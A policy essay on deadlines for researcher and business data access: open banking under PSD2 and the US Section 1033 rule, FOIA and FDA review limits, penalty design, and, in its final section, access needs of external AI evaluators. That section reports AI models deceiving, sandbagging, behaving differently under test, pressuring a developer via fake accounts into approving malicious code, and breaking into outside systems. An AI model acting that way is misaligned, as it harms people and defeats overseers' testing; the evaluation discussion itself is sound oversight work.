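An interface that works 99.5% of the time is down for about 3.6 hours in a 30-day month. That would hardly matter to a budgeting app if the downtime were spread over many nights, but it would matter if it all fell on payday. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national bank regulators, therefore asks banks to publish availability figures for each day rather than only a quarterly average.

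If the interface fails, the app may fall back on logging in through the bank's ordinary customer website, identifying itself when it does, until the interface works again. Under the standards, the interface is presumed to have failed when five requests in a row get no reply within 30 seconds. A regulator can exempt a bank from offering this fallback if the interface meets the standards and businesses have used it widely for at least three months. If the interface then falls short for more than two weeks, the regulator must withdraw the exemption, and the bank has at most two months to provide the fallback.

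This sanction is clever because it takes effect within minutes, without an investigation or a fine. It also gives banks a reason to build a good interface, since an exempt bank can keep other companies' software off its customer website. The closest equivalent for researchers is the Commission's position that X may not ban eligible researchers from scraping public posts. Nobody has designed a fallback for internal data, and it is hard to see what it would be.

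### Launch dates in the UK and the EU

In February 2017 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered the nine largest banks to open standard interfaces by 13 January 2018. Four were ready, and the CMA extended the deadline for the other five, in several cases by only a few weeks. Bank of Ireland got until September 2018, and Santander got an extra year for its private bank, Cater Allen.

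The CMA could not fine banks for breaking the order. It could issue formal directions, publish them and go to court. Parliament gave it the power to impose fines only in 2024. But the order made the nine banks pay for a separate body to write a common technical standard and monitor the results. This may have mattered more than a fine, because outsiders could see which bank was behind, and an app that worked with one bank needed few changes to work with the next.

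Widespread use came well after the interfaces were built. UK open banking had a million users in January 2020, two years after its launch, 10 million in July 2024 and more than 15 million a year later. An evaluation based on the first year of use would have made the law look like a failure.

In the rest of the EU, banks had to offer a test version of their interface by 14 March 2019 and a working one by 14 September. The six months in between gave businesses time to find faults before they depended on the interface, but many interfaces were still poor at the September deadline. The German regulator, BaFin, decided in August 2019 that German banks' interfaces were not yet good enough to exempt the banks from the fallback. The UK, then a member state, let businesses keep using customer logins until March 2020.

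A longer extension, to 31 December 2020, applied to stronger identity checks for online card payments, not to the interfaces. Both requirements became compulsory on the same day in September 2019.

Some banks had an interface by the deadline but made it tiresome to use, for example by making customers prove their identity more often than necessary. The EBA described such obstacles in June 2020. In February 2021 it told national regulators to act, with fines if necessary, against banks that had not removed them by 30 April, more than 19 months after the interfaces were due. PSD2 leaves penalties to national law, so it is difficult to compare how strictly regulators enforced this.

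Even so, the interfaces have proved useful to businesses that nobody had in mind when the EU adopted PSD2 in 2015. *AI's Back Door to Finance* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the AI company Perplexity and the data company Plaid launched AI-powered financial analysis in 17 European countries in November 2026. They could build on existing access rights, whereas a case-by-case procedure would have required new applications for a new use like this.

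PSD2's replacement is nearly finished. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on the new directive and regulation on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none, but that Parliament still had to vote. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* reports that the regulation's measures will apply in stages 18 to 21 months after publication. If the regulation were published in January 2027, banks would have until at least July 2028 to comply.

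### A US deadline suspended before it took effect

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US financial reform law, gives consumers a right to their financial data under rules that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes. Congress set no deadline for those rules, and the CFPB did not finalise them until October 2024. Under the CFPB's *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024), banks and other providers must give data on request to consumers and the third parties they authorise. Providers cannot charge for access, and their interfaces must answer at least 99.5% of requests properly each month.

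The CFPB announced that the largest institutions would have to comply by 1 April 2026 and the smallest covered institutions by 1 April 2030. Orrick's *The CFPB's Final Rule on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024) notes that the first date was later than the one in the draft. Industry groups still sued within hours of the rule's release, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Section 1033 Rule on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024).

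After the change of government in January 2025, the CFPB stopped defending its own rule. In May it told the court that it now considered the rule unlawful, according to the timeline in Open Banking Tracker's *Section 1033*. In July it announced that it would substantially revise the rule, and in August it reopened the questions of fees, security, privacy and which third parties may have access. On 29 October 2025, five months before the first compliance date of 1 April 2026, the court barred it from enforcing the rule during the revision. When that date came, the rule was still formally in place but had no practical effect, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026).

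The replacement has also been slow. In January 2026 the CFPB dropped its plan for an interim rule and chose the full procedure with public comments, according to CU Times' *CFPB shifts to full rulemaking for Section 1033 rewrite* (2026). By early August it had sent a draft to the White House office that reviews regulations, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026). In late November, Nolan still described the 2024 rule as suspended.

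PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) predicts that the new version will lift the ban on fees. This could matter as much as a new date, because a small company that has a right to data but can't afford the fee is in much the same position as the researchers to whom X offered its commercial tiers. Experts quoted in Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) predict that either the banks or the financial technology companies will sue, depending on how the rule treats fees, so the next date may not hold either.

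The 17 months between the final rule and its first compliance date were meant for building interfaces, but they also gave opponents time to sue and a new government time to change course. A shorter period would have reduced that risk, but the UK gave its banks about 11 months and five of the nine needed longer. Who can change the date probably matters more than the length of the period. An agency set the American date, so the same agency under new leadership could abandon it. Moving a date set in the statute would have required an act of Congress, although a court could still have suspended the rules that made it workable.

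### The EU's withdrawn plan for other financial data

PSD2 covers payment accounts, which leaves out most investments, insurance and pensions. In June 2023 the European Commission proposed the Financial Data Access regulation (FiDA) to extend data access to these. The proposal would have given companies 18 months from the law's entry into force to join data-sharing schemes, and 24 months to start sharing. Parliament and the Council both wanted to give them more time, according to Linklaters' *Design of EU open finance rules set to move to next stage*.

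In December 2024 the Council proposed three phases, at 24, 36 and 48 months. Some member states later asked for a "demand-driven approach", under which companies would build interfaces only for data that someone had shown a demand for. The European Commission's *Options for finalising trilogue negotiations* (2026), a staff paper without official standing, objected that companies would then decide when the law applied to them, and that some data might never become available in some countries.

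The compromise in that paper had a similar weakness. Savings, consumer loans and motor insurance would have had a firm date, 24 months after entry into force. For mortgages, investments and other insurance, the duty would have started only if the Commission adopted a further regulation, which it could not do until 36 or 48 months after entry into force. An app developer could have planned around only the first date.

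Demand was also harder to demonstrate than it had been for PSD2. Hogan Lovells' *FiDA Impact Report* points out that PSD2 regulated something companies were already doing, whereas FiDA was supposed to create new services. Under PSD2, businesses that already read bank account data could test the new interfaces and complain about the bad ones. FiDA had few such users, and they were harder to identify than the companies that would have to pay for the interfaces. Nolan thinks AI assistants that compare mortgages and pensions would now supply the demand, and cites the Commission's estimate of €4.6 billion to €12.4 billion in annual benefits. Nolan also accepts that the companies had legitimate concerns about cost, confidentiality and security.

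In February 2025, a draft of the Commission's work programme listed FiDA for withdrawal, but the final version kept it, as Comte reported in *Financial data access regulation retained in EU Commission's final work program* (2025). On 4 November 2026, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal within six months. According to Domain Brief's *Die EU-Kommission will den Entwurf zum Zugang zu Finanzdaten zurückziehen*, the Commission's reasons were that negotiations had stopped in June 2025 and that no majority in the Council was in sight. The German cooperative banks' association welcomed the decision in BVR's *Neustart für Open Finance* (2026).

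### Which research questions an interface could answer

A permanent interface suits bank accounts because banks all hold much the same data. A payment at any bank has a date, an amount and a recipient, so engineers can agree on a format once. Without a shared format, access suffers even if customers want it. The Kansas City Fed's *Open Banking* lists a lack of standardisation among the barriers to wider use in the United States.

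Some platform data is just as regular, such as public posts, advertisements and counts of removed content. If this data were available through a permanent interface, researchers could complete the wait for authorisation before they had a research question.

But much research needs data that nobody has requested before. An interface designed in advance might well have had no field for the off-platform sharing that the Dutch team wanted to study on TikTok. Engineers would then have had to build something new for this one project, and someone would have had to decide whether it was worth building.

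Consent is another difficulty. A bank customer can agree to share their own account data, but a researcher can't ask each of the millions of people whose posts or medical records are in a dataset. Someone else has to weigh those people's interests, and the outcome depends on the project. Authorising a research team once, as regulators do with a budgeting app, would save time on checking its identity and security, but someone would still have to decide whether the team's next question justifies access to people's health records.

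An interface also contains only what its designers thought to include, so researchers who relied on it would mostly study risks that somebody had already foreseen. A permanent interface for AI testers would have the same limitation. It could make known tests quick to repeat but might lack what a new test needs.

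## Writing a deadline that leads to usable access

UK law does not yet set a deadline for giving researchers access to platform data. Section 125 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lets the government make regulations requiring online services, such as social networks and search engines, to provide information for independent research into online safety. The regulations may cover applications, safeguards, fees, penalties and appeals. The section sets no time limit for any of these, and no date by which the government must make the regulations.

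Whoever drafts the regulations will have a lot of freedom. Independent research means any research not done on behalf of a regulated service, so researchers don't need a university post unless the regulations require one. The regulations cannot require anyone to breach data protection law or disclose legally privileged material. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first set of regulations, but later sets stand unless either House annuls them, so correcting a time limit should be easier than introducing one.

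*Final report* (Gardener, 2026) summarises the advice published in September 2026 by a taskforce that Smart Data Research UK, a public research programme, had set up. The taskforce wants clearer guidance on scraping and better ways for people to donate their own data. Its most ambitious proposal is a statutory intermediary, an independent organisation that could accredit researchers and manage secure access. Boutopoulou, the lead author, describes a staged approach that begins with the legal and governance foundations. The time limits should be set in that first stage, because they determine how many staff the intermediary will need.

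### What the 20-day limit did for freedom of information

The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) shows how the limit of 20 working days in the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) works in practice. Agencies received 1.7 million requests in the 2025 fiscal year and finished 1.6 million. At the end of the year, 339,671 requests were past the limit, 27% more than a year earlier. At the same pace, agencies would have needed almost 11 weeks to clear them, even with no new requests.

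Simple FOIA requests took an average of 49 days, compared with 23 days ten years earlier. *Is the Freedom of Information Act becoming too slow to matter?* (WNA News, 2026) reports an average of 257 days for complex requests, based on the waits that 328 of 410 FOIA offices list publicly. The Department of Justice, however, reports that three quarters of complex requests were finished within 100 days. The figures probably differ because the analysis averaged across offices, while the department counted requests, most of which go to a few large agencies. The department's national figure is therefore a poor guide to how long a small, slow office will take.

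The limit may still have some effect. Fifty-eight agencies finished their simple requests in an average of 20 days or less, and nobody knows how long the others would take without a limit. But the number of full-time staff fell by 14% in 2025 while requests rose by 14%, so each employee had about a third more new requests. In 2024, FOIA officers had already told GAO, the US Congress's audit office, that staffing and complex requests were causing the backlog. A limit in days can make an office prioritize requests, but the office still needs enough staff to handle them.

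### What review deadlines did for drug approvals

Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees towards the cost of reviewing their applications, and in return the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works to target dates. By 2008 it had promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The fees provided about half of the $680 million the agency planned to spend on new drug reviews in 2008, so the deadline alone doesn't explain the faster reviews.

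The faster reviews may have missed some safety problems. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) studied 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004, 97 of them within the two months before the deadline. Of those 97, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or got a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US label, compared with 3% of the other 216.

The FDA replied that its records differed from the study's. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency could not reproduce the numbers, and that one of its officials said the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline. Janet Woodcock, its head of drug evaluation, said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready.

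Carpenter corrected the figures that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety* gives the new rates as 15% for 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% for 226 others. The risk near the deadline was now three times as high as for other drugs, down from more than four times. He admitted omitting four or five warnings but said the FDA had missed a number of them too. Since 15% of 88 is only about 13 drugs, a few disputed cases noticeably change the rate.

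Researchers argued for years about whether deadlines made approvals less safe. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that those approvals led to more safety problems. They suspected that deadlines harmed the last stage of review, when reviewers settle the label and warnings. In *Time Enough for Safety*, the economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they considered errors in the data, accounted for other plausible causes and found no statistically significant link between approvals made before deadlines and safety problems.

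Removing the deadline might not have removed the rush. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that about 15% of US drug approvals fell in December, and 21% in a group of European and Asian countries, although no rule required it. An even spread would put about 8% in each month. The December drugs also had more reported side effects, even compared with other drugs for the same disease. They think officials were trying to finish pending work before the new year.

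It is well established that decisions bunch before deadlines, and plausible but disputed that this harms their quality. Cohen and colleagues think that drug regulators lean towards approval because people count approvals. Rushed decisions on data access might instead lean towards refusal. An official who approves a project that later leaks personal data would get the blame, whereas a refusal also closes the file and hardly anyone notices. The Irish regulator's refusal of the Dutch TikTok application on day 78 of 80 fits this pattern, but a single case could as easily be a coincidence.

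A practical remedy is to have a second reader review decisions made in the last week before the deadline, with authority to correct refusals based on a formality. Cohen and colleagues propose a similar check for drugs, a holding period in which the regulator re-examines some of the approvals from its busiest weeks. Opening a new scheme in stages also helps, because if everyone can apply from the same morning, the first deadlines all fall on the same day.

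### Whom the deadline binds

A drafter could set a deadline only for the authority, as the DSA mostly does, and let the authority choose each delivery date. This suits unusual requests but leaves the researcher without a date to plan around. Setting deadlines for both the authority and the data holder, as the EU health regulation does, solves this problem. The UK power allows this approach, since the regulations may place duties on the services and on Ofcom, the communications regulator, or another body that runs the scheme.

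A single delivery limit can't suit every dataset, so section 125 usefully lets the regulations treat different kinds of service, researcher and information differently. They could, for example, allow 10 working days for a table the company already keeps, 30 for a new extract from existing records, and up to 90, as set by the authority, for anything that needs new software. Companies would then argue about which group a request belongs to. The authority should decide that when it approves the project, so that the argument doesn't delay delivery.

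Who the deadline should bind also depends on the type of intermediary. Ofcom's *Researchers’ access to information from regulated online services* distinguishes three: one that provides direct access, one that sends notices to services, and a repository. In Smart Data Research UK's *Written evidence to the House of Commons Science Innovation and Technology Committee* (2026), the taskforce recommended a repository for the most sensitive and socially urgent platform data. If companies deposit such data every month, the deadline applies to the deposits, and a researcher waits only for approval. This arrangement has the same advantages and weaknesses as the banks' permanent interfaces. Other data would still require notices to individual companies.

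A single deadline for the whole process, from application to usable data, is attractive to researchers but hard to enforce, because if the authority and the data holder both contribute to a delay, each can blame the other. It works better as a published target, with separate binding deadlines for the authority and the data holder.

### When an application counts as complete

If the deadline runs from submission, as under the DSA, the authority can't delay its start. But it has to decide on incomplete applications, and the easiest decision is to refuse them. Starting the deadline when the application is complete, as in the health regulation, gives the authority time to help the applicant but also lets it control when the deadline begins.

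The two can be combined. The authority publishes a checklist and has, say, ten working days after submission to name everything that is missing. If it says nothing in that time, the application counts as complete from the day the researcher submitted it. Findata, which once had serious delays, does a routine check within a week, so such a step is feasible.

The completeness check should cover only whether the required documents are there. The authority should judge the quality of a security plan when it decides on the application, because an authority that can call a weak plan "incomplete" can postpone its deadline indefinitely. If a document is in the wrong language or lacks a signature, the authority should list the problem and give the applicant two or three weeks to fix it.

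### How often the clock may stop

If an authority with a 60-day limit asks five questions one at a time and stops the clock for two weeks each time, it adds ten weeks to the wait without using any of the 60 days. If it may stop the clock only once, it has a good reason to send all five questions together, which adds two weeks.

US lawmakers changed FOIA partly for this reason. Since the end of 2008, according to the Department of Justice, agencies have been able to stop the 20-day clock once to ask the requester for information, and otherwise only to settle questions about fees.

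If the clock can stop only once, an official who finds a new problem in the applicant's answer may refuse the application because there is no time to ask about it. The law can reduce this risk by allowing further questions while the clock runs, plus one extension of fixed length. The reason for an extension should be specific to the application, such as a transfer of data abroad. The health regulation also allows extensions for a general backlog, but this is a poor reason because the backlog will still be there when the extension ends.

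### What silence means

Automatic approval when a deadline passes is the most attractive rule for applicants, but it is also the most dangerous for the people whose data they request. The EU dropped it from the health regulation before adoption. It suits small decisions that wouldn't expose anyone's medical records or private messages if an official missed the deadline, such as whether an application is complete, whether a colleague at the same university may join an approved team, or whether the access period moves when the data arrive late.

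If silence counts as a refusal, the applicant can appeal from a known date. But the authority could dispose of difficult applications by ignoring them, leaving applicants with no reasons to argue against. The rule is only useful if the appeal goes to someone who can decide the application, unlike the Irish reviewer, who can only recommend that the regulator reconsider. The UK power covers appeals, so the government could use it to create an appeal to someone who can decide.

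FOIA lets requesters sue once the deadline has passed. A court can order an unwilling agency to act, but lawsuits favour organisations with lawyers, and agencies spent about $51 million on litigation in 2025, nearly 8% of the total cost of FOIA. For a research team with a two-year grant, a quick appeal is more useful than a right to sue, though that right should exist in case the appeal fails.

The law could also make a late authority pay the applicant, as Dutch law does for many official decisions. The applicant first sends a written notice that the decision is late, and the authority then has two more weeks to decide, according to Government.nl's *Periodic penalty payment for an authority's failure to take a timely decision*. *Penalty for late decision*, by the law firm Law & More, lists the payments after that as €23 a day for two weeks, €35 a day for the next two and €45 a day for the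 last two, up to a total of €1,442.

People abused this scheme by filing freedom of information requests to collect the penalty, then up to €1,260 each. A minister's letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, put the cost of the abuse at €8 million to €14 million a year. Parliament removed such requests from the scheme in October 2016. SEO Economisch Onderzoek's *Evaluatie afschaffing dwangsomregeling Wet openbaarheid van bestuur*, an evaluation by a Dutch research institute, found that the abuse had almost disappeared but that waits seemed to have grown every year since. The minister gave the Tweede Kamer (2020) two competing explanations for the longer waits: requests had become larger and more complex, or officials had lost a reason to be punctual.

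Researchers who must prove their affiliation, funding and data security are unlikely to apply just to collect €1,442, so the abuse would probably not recur. But if the authority is late because it has too few staff, the penalty takes away money it could have spent on staff. The Dutch immigration service paid €3.4 million for late asylum decisions in 2022, according to EUAA, the EU's asylum agency. A government under pressure may well drop such penalties just when delays are at their worst. Dutch lawmakers had suspended the payments for delays between July 2020 and July 2021, but in July 2022 the country's highest administrative court declared the suspension non-binding because it left applicants without an effective guarantee of a timely decision.

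FOIA contains a milder version. An agency that misses the limit usually can't charge the requester for searching, as the Department of Justice's *Prohibition on Assessing Certain Fees When FOIA Time Limits Not Met* explains. But fees covered only 0.38% of the cost of FOIA in 2025, so agencies lose almost nothing by missing the limit.

### What proves delivery

The holder should not decide alone whether it has delivered. A workable rule is that the authority's request lists the tables, fields, dates and documentation required, and the holder reports when everything on the list is available. The researcher then has ten working days to report faults. If the authority confirms a serious fault, the holder counts as late from the original deadline, as though it had delivered nothing.

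This rule is strict, but if a faulty delivery stopped the clock, a company could send half-empty tables on the last day and gain months while everyone argued about them.

The researcher also needs a way to find faults in data that nobody outside the company has seen. They can compare totals with the platform's public reports or search for items known to exist, as Bekavac and Mayer did. If a platform publicly reports removing 2 million posts in a month and the dataset contains 1.1 million, the company should have to explain the difference. Neither check would catch a missing column the researcher didn't know about, so the authority also needs the power to inspect the original database. Section 125 expressly allows powers of entry, inspection and audit.

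The company holding the data also needs some protection. Large datasets nearly always contain errors, and a research team that falls behind with its own work may be tempted to blame the data. If a researcher finds a fault after six months, the company should be given a deadline to repair it and penalized only if it knew about the fault or misses that deadline.

### Who pays for the authority's staff

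The money to handle requests can come from taxpayers, applicants or the companies that hold the data. FOIA offices rely almost entirely on taxpayers, and their staff shrank in a year of record demand. Income from applicants' fees rises with the workload, but fees keep out researchers without large grants, and Findata's fees cover only about a quarter of its costs.

Judging by the FDA, charging companies fees has the best record of speeding up agency work. Carpenter thought Congress should rely less on deadlines and more on a big increase in full-time staff. In 2008, FDA commissioner Andrew von Eschenbach complained that a new 180-day limit for answering certain petitions about generic drugs came with no extra funding, so the agency would have to take staff from other duties and might miss existing obligations.

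An authority might go easy on the companies that pay for it. A company has little leverage if its levy is based on its size and is owed whatever the authority decides. It is riskier to renew the levy every few years in negotiations with the industry, or to make it depend on meeting the deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a budget cut affects an agency at once, while the consequences of a bad decision are uncertain and may take years to appear. Section 125 allows fees from both applicants and services, so the UK could charge the companies and let researchers apply for free.

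### How much a day of delay should cost the holder

All the numbers in this example are invented. A platform gains €20,000 for every day it withholds a dataset, partly because its engineers can do other work and partly because it avoids bad publicity. It could hold out for 300 days and gain €6 million. The law provides for a fine of €20 million. The platform puts the chance of a fine at 25% and expects to pay it in four years, after an investigation and a court case. If the platform can earn 10% a year on its money in the meantime, the fine costs it the following today:

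25% × €20 million ÷ 1.1⁴ ≈ €3.4 million

The platform gains €2.6 million by delaying. The low chance of a fine matters more than the four-year wait, because even an immediate fine would have an expected cost of only €5 million. Delaying would be unprofitable if the fine exceeded €35 million or the chance of being fined were at least 44%. A four-year wait is plausible, since the Commission took two years to fine X and the court case is still going on.

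The fixed fine is also weak because, once the platform is in breach, each further day of delay adds nothing to the fine and still earns the platform €20,000.

If the fine were replaced with a penalty of €30,000 a day, starting automatically on the first day after the deadline, a 300-day delay would cost €9 million and no longer be profitable. More importantly, the platform would lose a net €10,000 on each late day, so it would save money by delivering on day 12 rather than day 13. This would still work if the platform expected to escape a quarter of the penalties, because the remaining €22,500 a day is more than the €20,000 it gains.

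Most of the improvement comes from the automatic start. If the authority first had to investigate, with the same 25% chance and the same four years, a penalty of €30,000 a day would have an expected present cost to the platform of about €5,100 a day. The rate would have to exceed €117,000 a day to have any effect. The DSA's periodic penalty payments are closer to this model, since the Commission imposes them by decision, while the health regulation's daily penalty is closer to an automatic start.

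A capped daily penalty has the same problem as a fixed fine. If the penalties in the example stopped after 60 days, at €1.8 million, a platform that could delay access for more than 90 days would pay and wait. Even an uncapped penalty can fail if the gain from delay is concentrated on one date. If keeping a study out of the news until an election 30 days after the deadline is worth €4 million to a platform, €900,000 in penalties won't deter it. The authority could set a higher rate in advance for data that researchers need by a particular date.

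Some holders are late because the work is harder than anyone expected, and a heavy penalty could push them to deliver poor data quickly. They should be able to request an extension before the deadline, with evidence, and get an answer within days. A holder that disputes a penalty should pay first and be refunded with interest if it wins, because otherwise holders could delay every penalty by going to court. The UK regulations may include monetary penalties. Section 125 sets no maximum for them, although it limits the punishment for any criminal offence the regulations create.

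### Signs that a deadline is failing

Each of these rules gives someone a way to meet the deadline without giving access. If the clock starts only when an application is complete, an authority can delay the start by returning applications as incomplete. Signs of this would include a rising share of returns, several rounds of questions for each application, and a growing gap between submission and the official start. US agencies closed about 151,000 requests in 2025 as improper or too vaguely described, roughly 9% of the total. Many probably were, so the number alone proves little. It would be more suspicious if the share jumped after a new time limit took effect, or if identically worded requests succeeded elsewhere.

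When the deadline runs from submission, the risk is that reviewers will refuse applications near the end just to meet it. Decisions would cluster shortly before the limit, and some clustering is natural because hard cases take longest and people work towards dates. A sharp rise in the refusal rate in the last days is a bad sign, especially if an email could have resolved the reasons for refusal. If many of those applicants succeed at the second attempt with nearly the same project, the first refusals served mainly to meet the deadline.

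Data delivered under a strict deadline can arrive on time but be useless. Signs of faulty deliveries include requests for replacement data, long gaps between the first login and the first analysis, and approved projects that publish nothing. The last sign takes years to appear, and research fails for many other reasons, so it makes sense to ask each team after a month whether it can do the analysis it proposed.

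Unlimited extensions are easy to spot if the authority publishes them. Withdrawals are easy to misread unless the authority asks applicants why they withdrew. The six withdrawals in Germany came from applicants who had another way to get public data, but applicants can also withdraw because they are tired of waiting for an answer.

Summary statistics can hide all of this. In 2025, US agencies ruled on 91% of requests for faster treatment within the legal limit of ten days, yet the average ruling took 25 days. If that average weights every request equally, the late 9% waited at least 188 days on average. An average of finished cases also leaves out everyone who is still waiting, so an office looks fast while it ignores its oldest files and slow in the year it finally deals with them.

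The best protection is to publish the dates of each application, without the applicant's name, so that outsiders can do their own calculations. A regulator should publish:

- the dates of submission, completeness, each stop and restart of the clock, and the decision
- the original limit and any extension, with the reason
- the outcome and, for refusals, the condition that the application failed
- the date the data were due, the date the holder reported delivery, and the date the researcher confirmed that the data were usable
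- confirmed faults and the time the holder took to repair them
- the number and age of all open cases, including those waiting for an applicant's answer
- the median wait, the wait that 90% of applicants stayed under, and the longest wait, from submission to usable data
- penalties charged and actually paid
- the number of staff who assess applications

With only a few dozen applications a year, a rival or a platform might guess which applicant an entry refers to. The regulator can wait until the project ends to publish the topic, but it should not need to withhold the dates.

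None of the three EU regimes settles all these points well. The table compares the DSA's procedure for internal platform data, the health data regulation, and the payment services directive (PSD2).

| Choice | Platform data (DSA) | Health data | Bank data (PSD2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Coordinator: 80 working days. Platform: date in the reasoned request, no maximum | Access body: 3 months to decide, 2 to prepare the data. Holder: 3 months | Bank: one date for a working interface, then each request within seconds |
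| Start of the clock | Submission | Complete application | Customer's consent and login |
| Stops and extensions | No pause, but an extension of any length with reasons | One 3-month extension each for decision and delivery, any length for preparation | None for single requests |
| Effect of silence | None set, so the applicant must use national law | None set, beyond a complaint or a court case | After five unanswered requests, the app may use the bank's customer website |
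| Proof of delivery | Platform notifies the coordinator and supplies documentation | Access body receives and checks the data | Same information as the customer sees, with published statistics |
| Consequence for a late holder | Fine or daily penalty by decision of the Commission | Daily penalty after a hearing of at most 4 weeks | Fallback access, plus national penalties |
| Who pays | Member state for the coordinator | Member state and applicants for the access body | Banks for the interface, national rules for the regulator |

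## What outside evaluators of frontier AI models need, and how much time they get

Under the laws on platform, health and bank data, a data holder meets its obligation once someone else can read the data. That is seldom enough for external evaluators, the outside testers of frontier AI models. They want to know how a model will behave in situations that haven't come up yet, so they usually need access to the model itself, and often to the developer's records and staff.

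### What an alignment evaluation tries to find out

An alignment evaluation might test whether a model deceives its users, breaks out of its developer's limits, or deliberately performs worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. The evaluator typically builds a situation where the model could do one of these things, runs it many times and records what happens. The evaluator then changes one detail, such as adding a note that nobody will check the work, and runs it again, which isn't possible with a fixed dataset.

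Suppose a model behaves well in all 3,000 runs of a test. If the runs are independent and resemble real use, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves in less than about 0.1% of cases (roughly three divided by the number of runs). A company that gives the model a million tasks could still see up to about 1,000 cases of misbehaviour. Tests that resemble real use are also hard to make, because a model may behave better when it detects a test.

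During an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, Claude Mythos 5, a model from the US company Anthropic, used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because the training had improved or because the models had noticed the test. A complete record of what each model did could fit both explanations, so telling them apart requires changing the test or looking inside the model.

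### What each form of access can answer

Two proposals from January 2026 sort access by how much of the system the evaluator can see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the same three levels and adds "outside-the-box" access to material around the model, such as source code, training data and the developer's own test results. By 2024, researchers were already arguing that black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit.

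With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model questions or tasks and studies the output. If the model is the released product, this shows what an ordinary customer could get it to do. But the product's safeguards can hide what the model can do without them, and query limits can leave too few results for reliable statistics. An evaluator limited to 100 runs a day needs a month for the 3,000 runs in the example.

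A version without safeguards lets evaluators tell whether a refusal comes from the model's own training or from a separate filter. If the released product refuses to write malicious code, for example, they can send the same request to the unfiltered version. The nonprofit METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, received both the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one.

OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw reasoning, the text it writes while working on a task. This text can show whether a harmful action was a mistake or part of a plan, and whether the model thought it was being tested, but only if the model writes these things down. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another AI safety group with early access, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5. The newer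 model may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without mentioning them.

This form of access may also be becoming less useful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI agents were weakening in pre-release tests. Such monitors often rely on the agent's reasoning as well as its actions.

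Grey-box access usually includes fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples that the evaluator chooses. If a model fails at a task but does it well after training on a handful of examples, it probably had the ability all along. Evaluators can also use fine-tuning to check whether good behaviour survives a little retraining. Grey-box access can also include the probability that the model assigned to each possible next word. Evaluators can use these probabilities to see that a model came close to giving a harmful answer, without running it thousands of times until the answer appears.

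White-box access covers the model's weights and its activations (the numbers it computes internally as it runs). An evaluator could look for a pattern in the activations that appears when the model recognises a test, suppress that pattern, and see whether the model behaves worse. Such an experiment could help settle the disagreement between AISI and Anthropic, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because the evaluator may have picked the wrong pattern or damaged something else by suppressing it.

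The labels "grey-box" and "white-box" are currently too loosely defined to use in a law. For example, *Expanding External Access* counts limited access to activations as grey-box, while *Frontier AI Auditing* lists full activations under white-box. An evaluator whose contract promised only "grey-box access" could receive very little access.

Other questions are about how training shaped the model. Earlier versions saved during training can show when a behaviour first appeared. If a model starts deceiving users only after a particular stage of training, the evaluator knows where to look for the cause. Training records can show whether the developer trained the model on situations much like the test. This matters because it is hard to tell whether companies' training simply taught their models to game the alignment benchmarks, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*.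 Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

Logs of the model's work show how it behaves outside designed tests, and they can supply material for more realistic ones. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model and its safety tests, includes forecasts of misaligned behaviour based on simulations with internal traffic. Outside evaluators couldn't reproduce those forecasts without access to the traffic.

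Logs are only useful if the company can find the right ones. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts to find these cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff discovered in August while assembling material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident.

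Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search turned up no further incidents of similar severity. This is reassuring, though an outside evaluator might reasonably want a different company's model to repeat the review. Anthropic found the fourth incident because it had to put files together for someone else.

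Interviews with staff can reveal what the documents leave out, such as failed experiments or doubts that nobody wrote down. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which concerned Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR read the report with and without redactions, received written answers to questions and interviewed employees. Employees may share the company's blind spots, so interviews work best when evaluators can check them against records.

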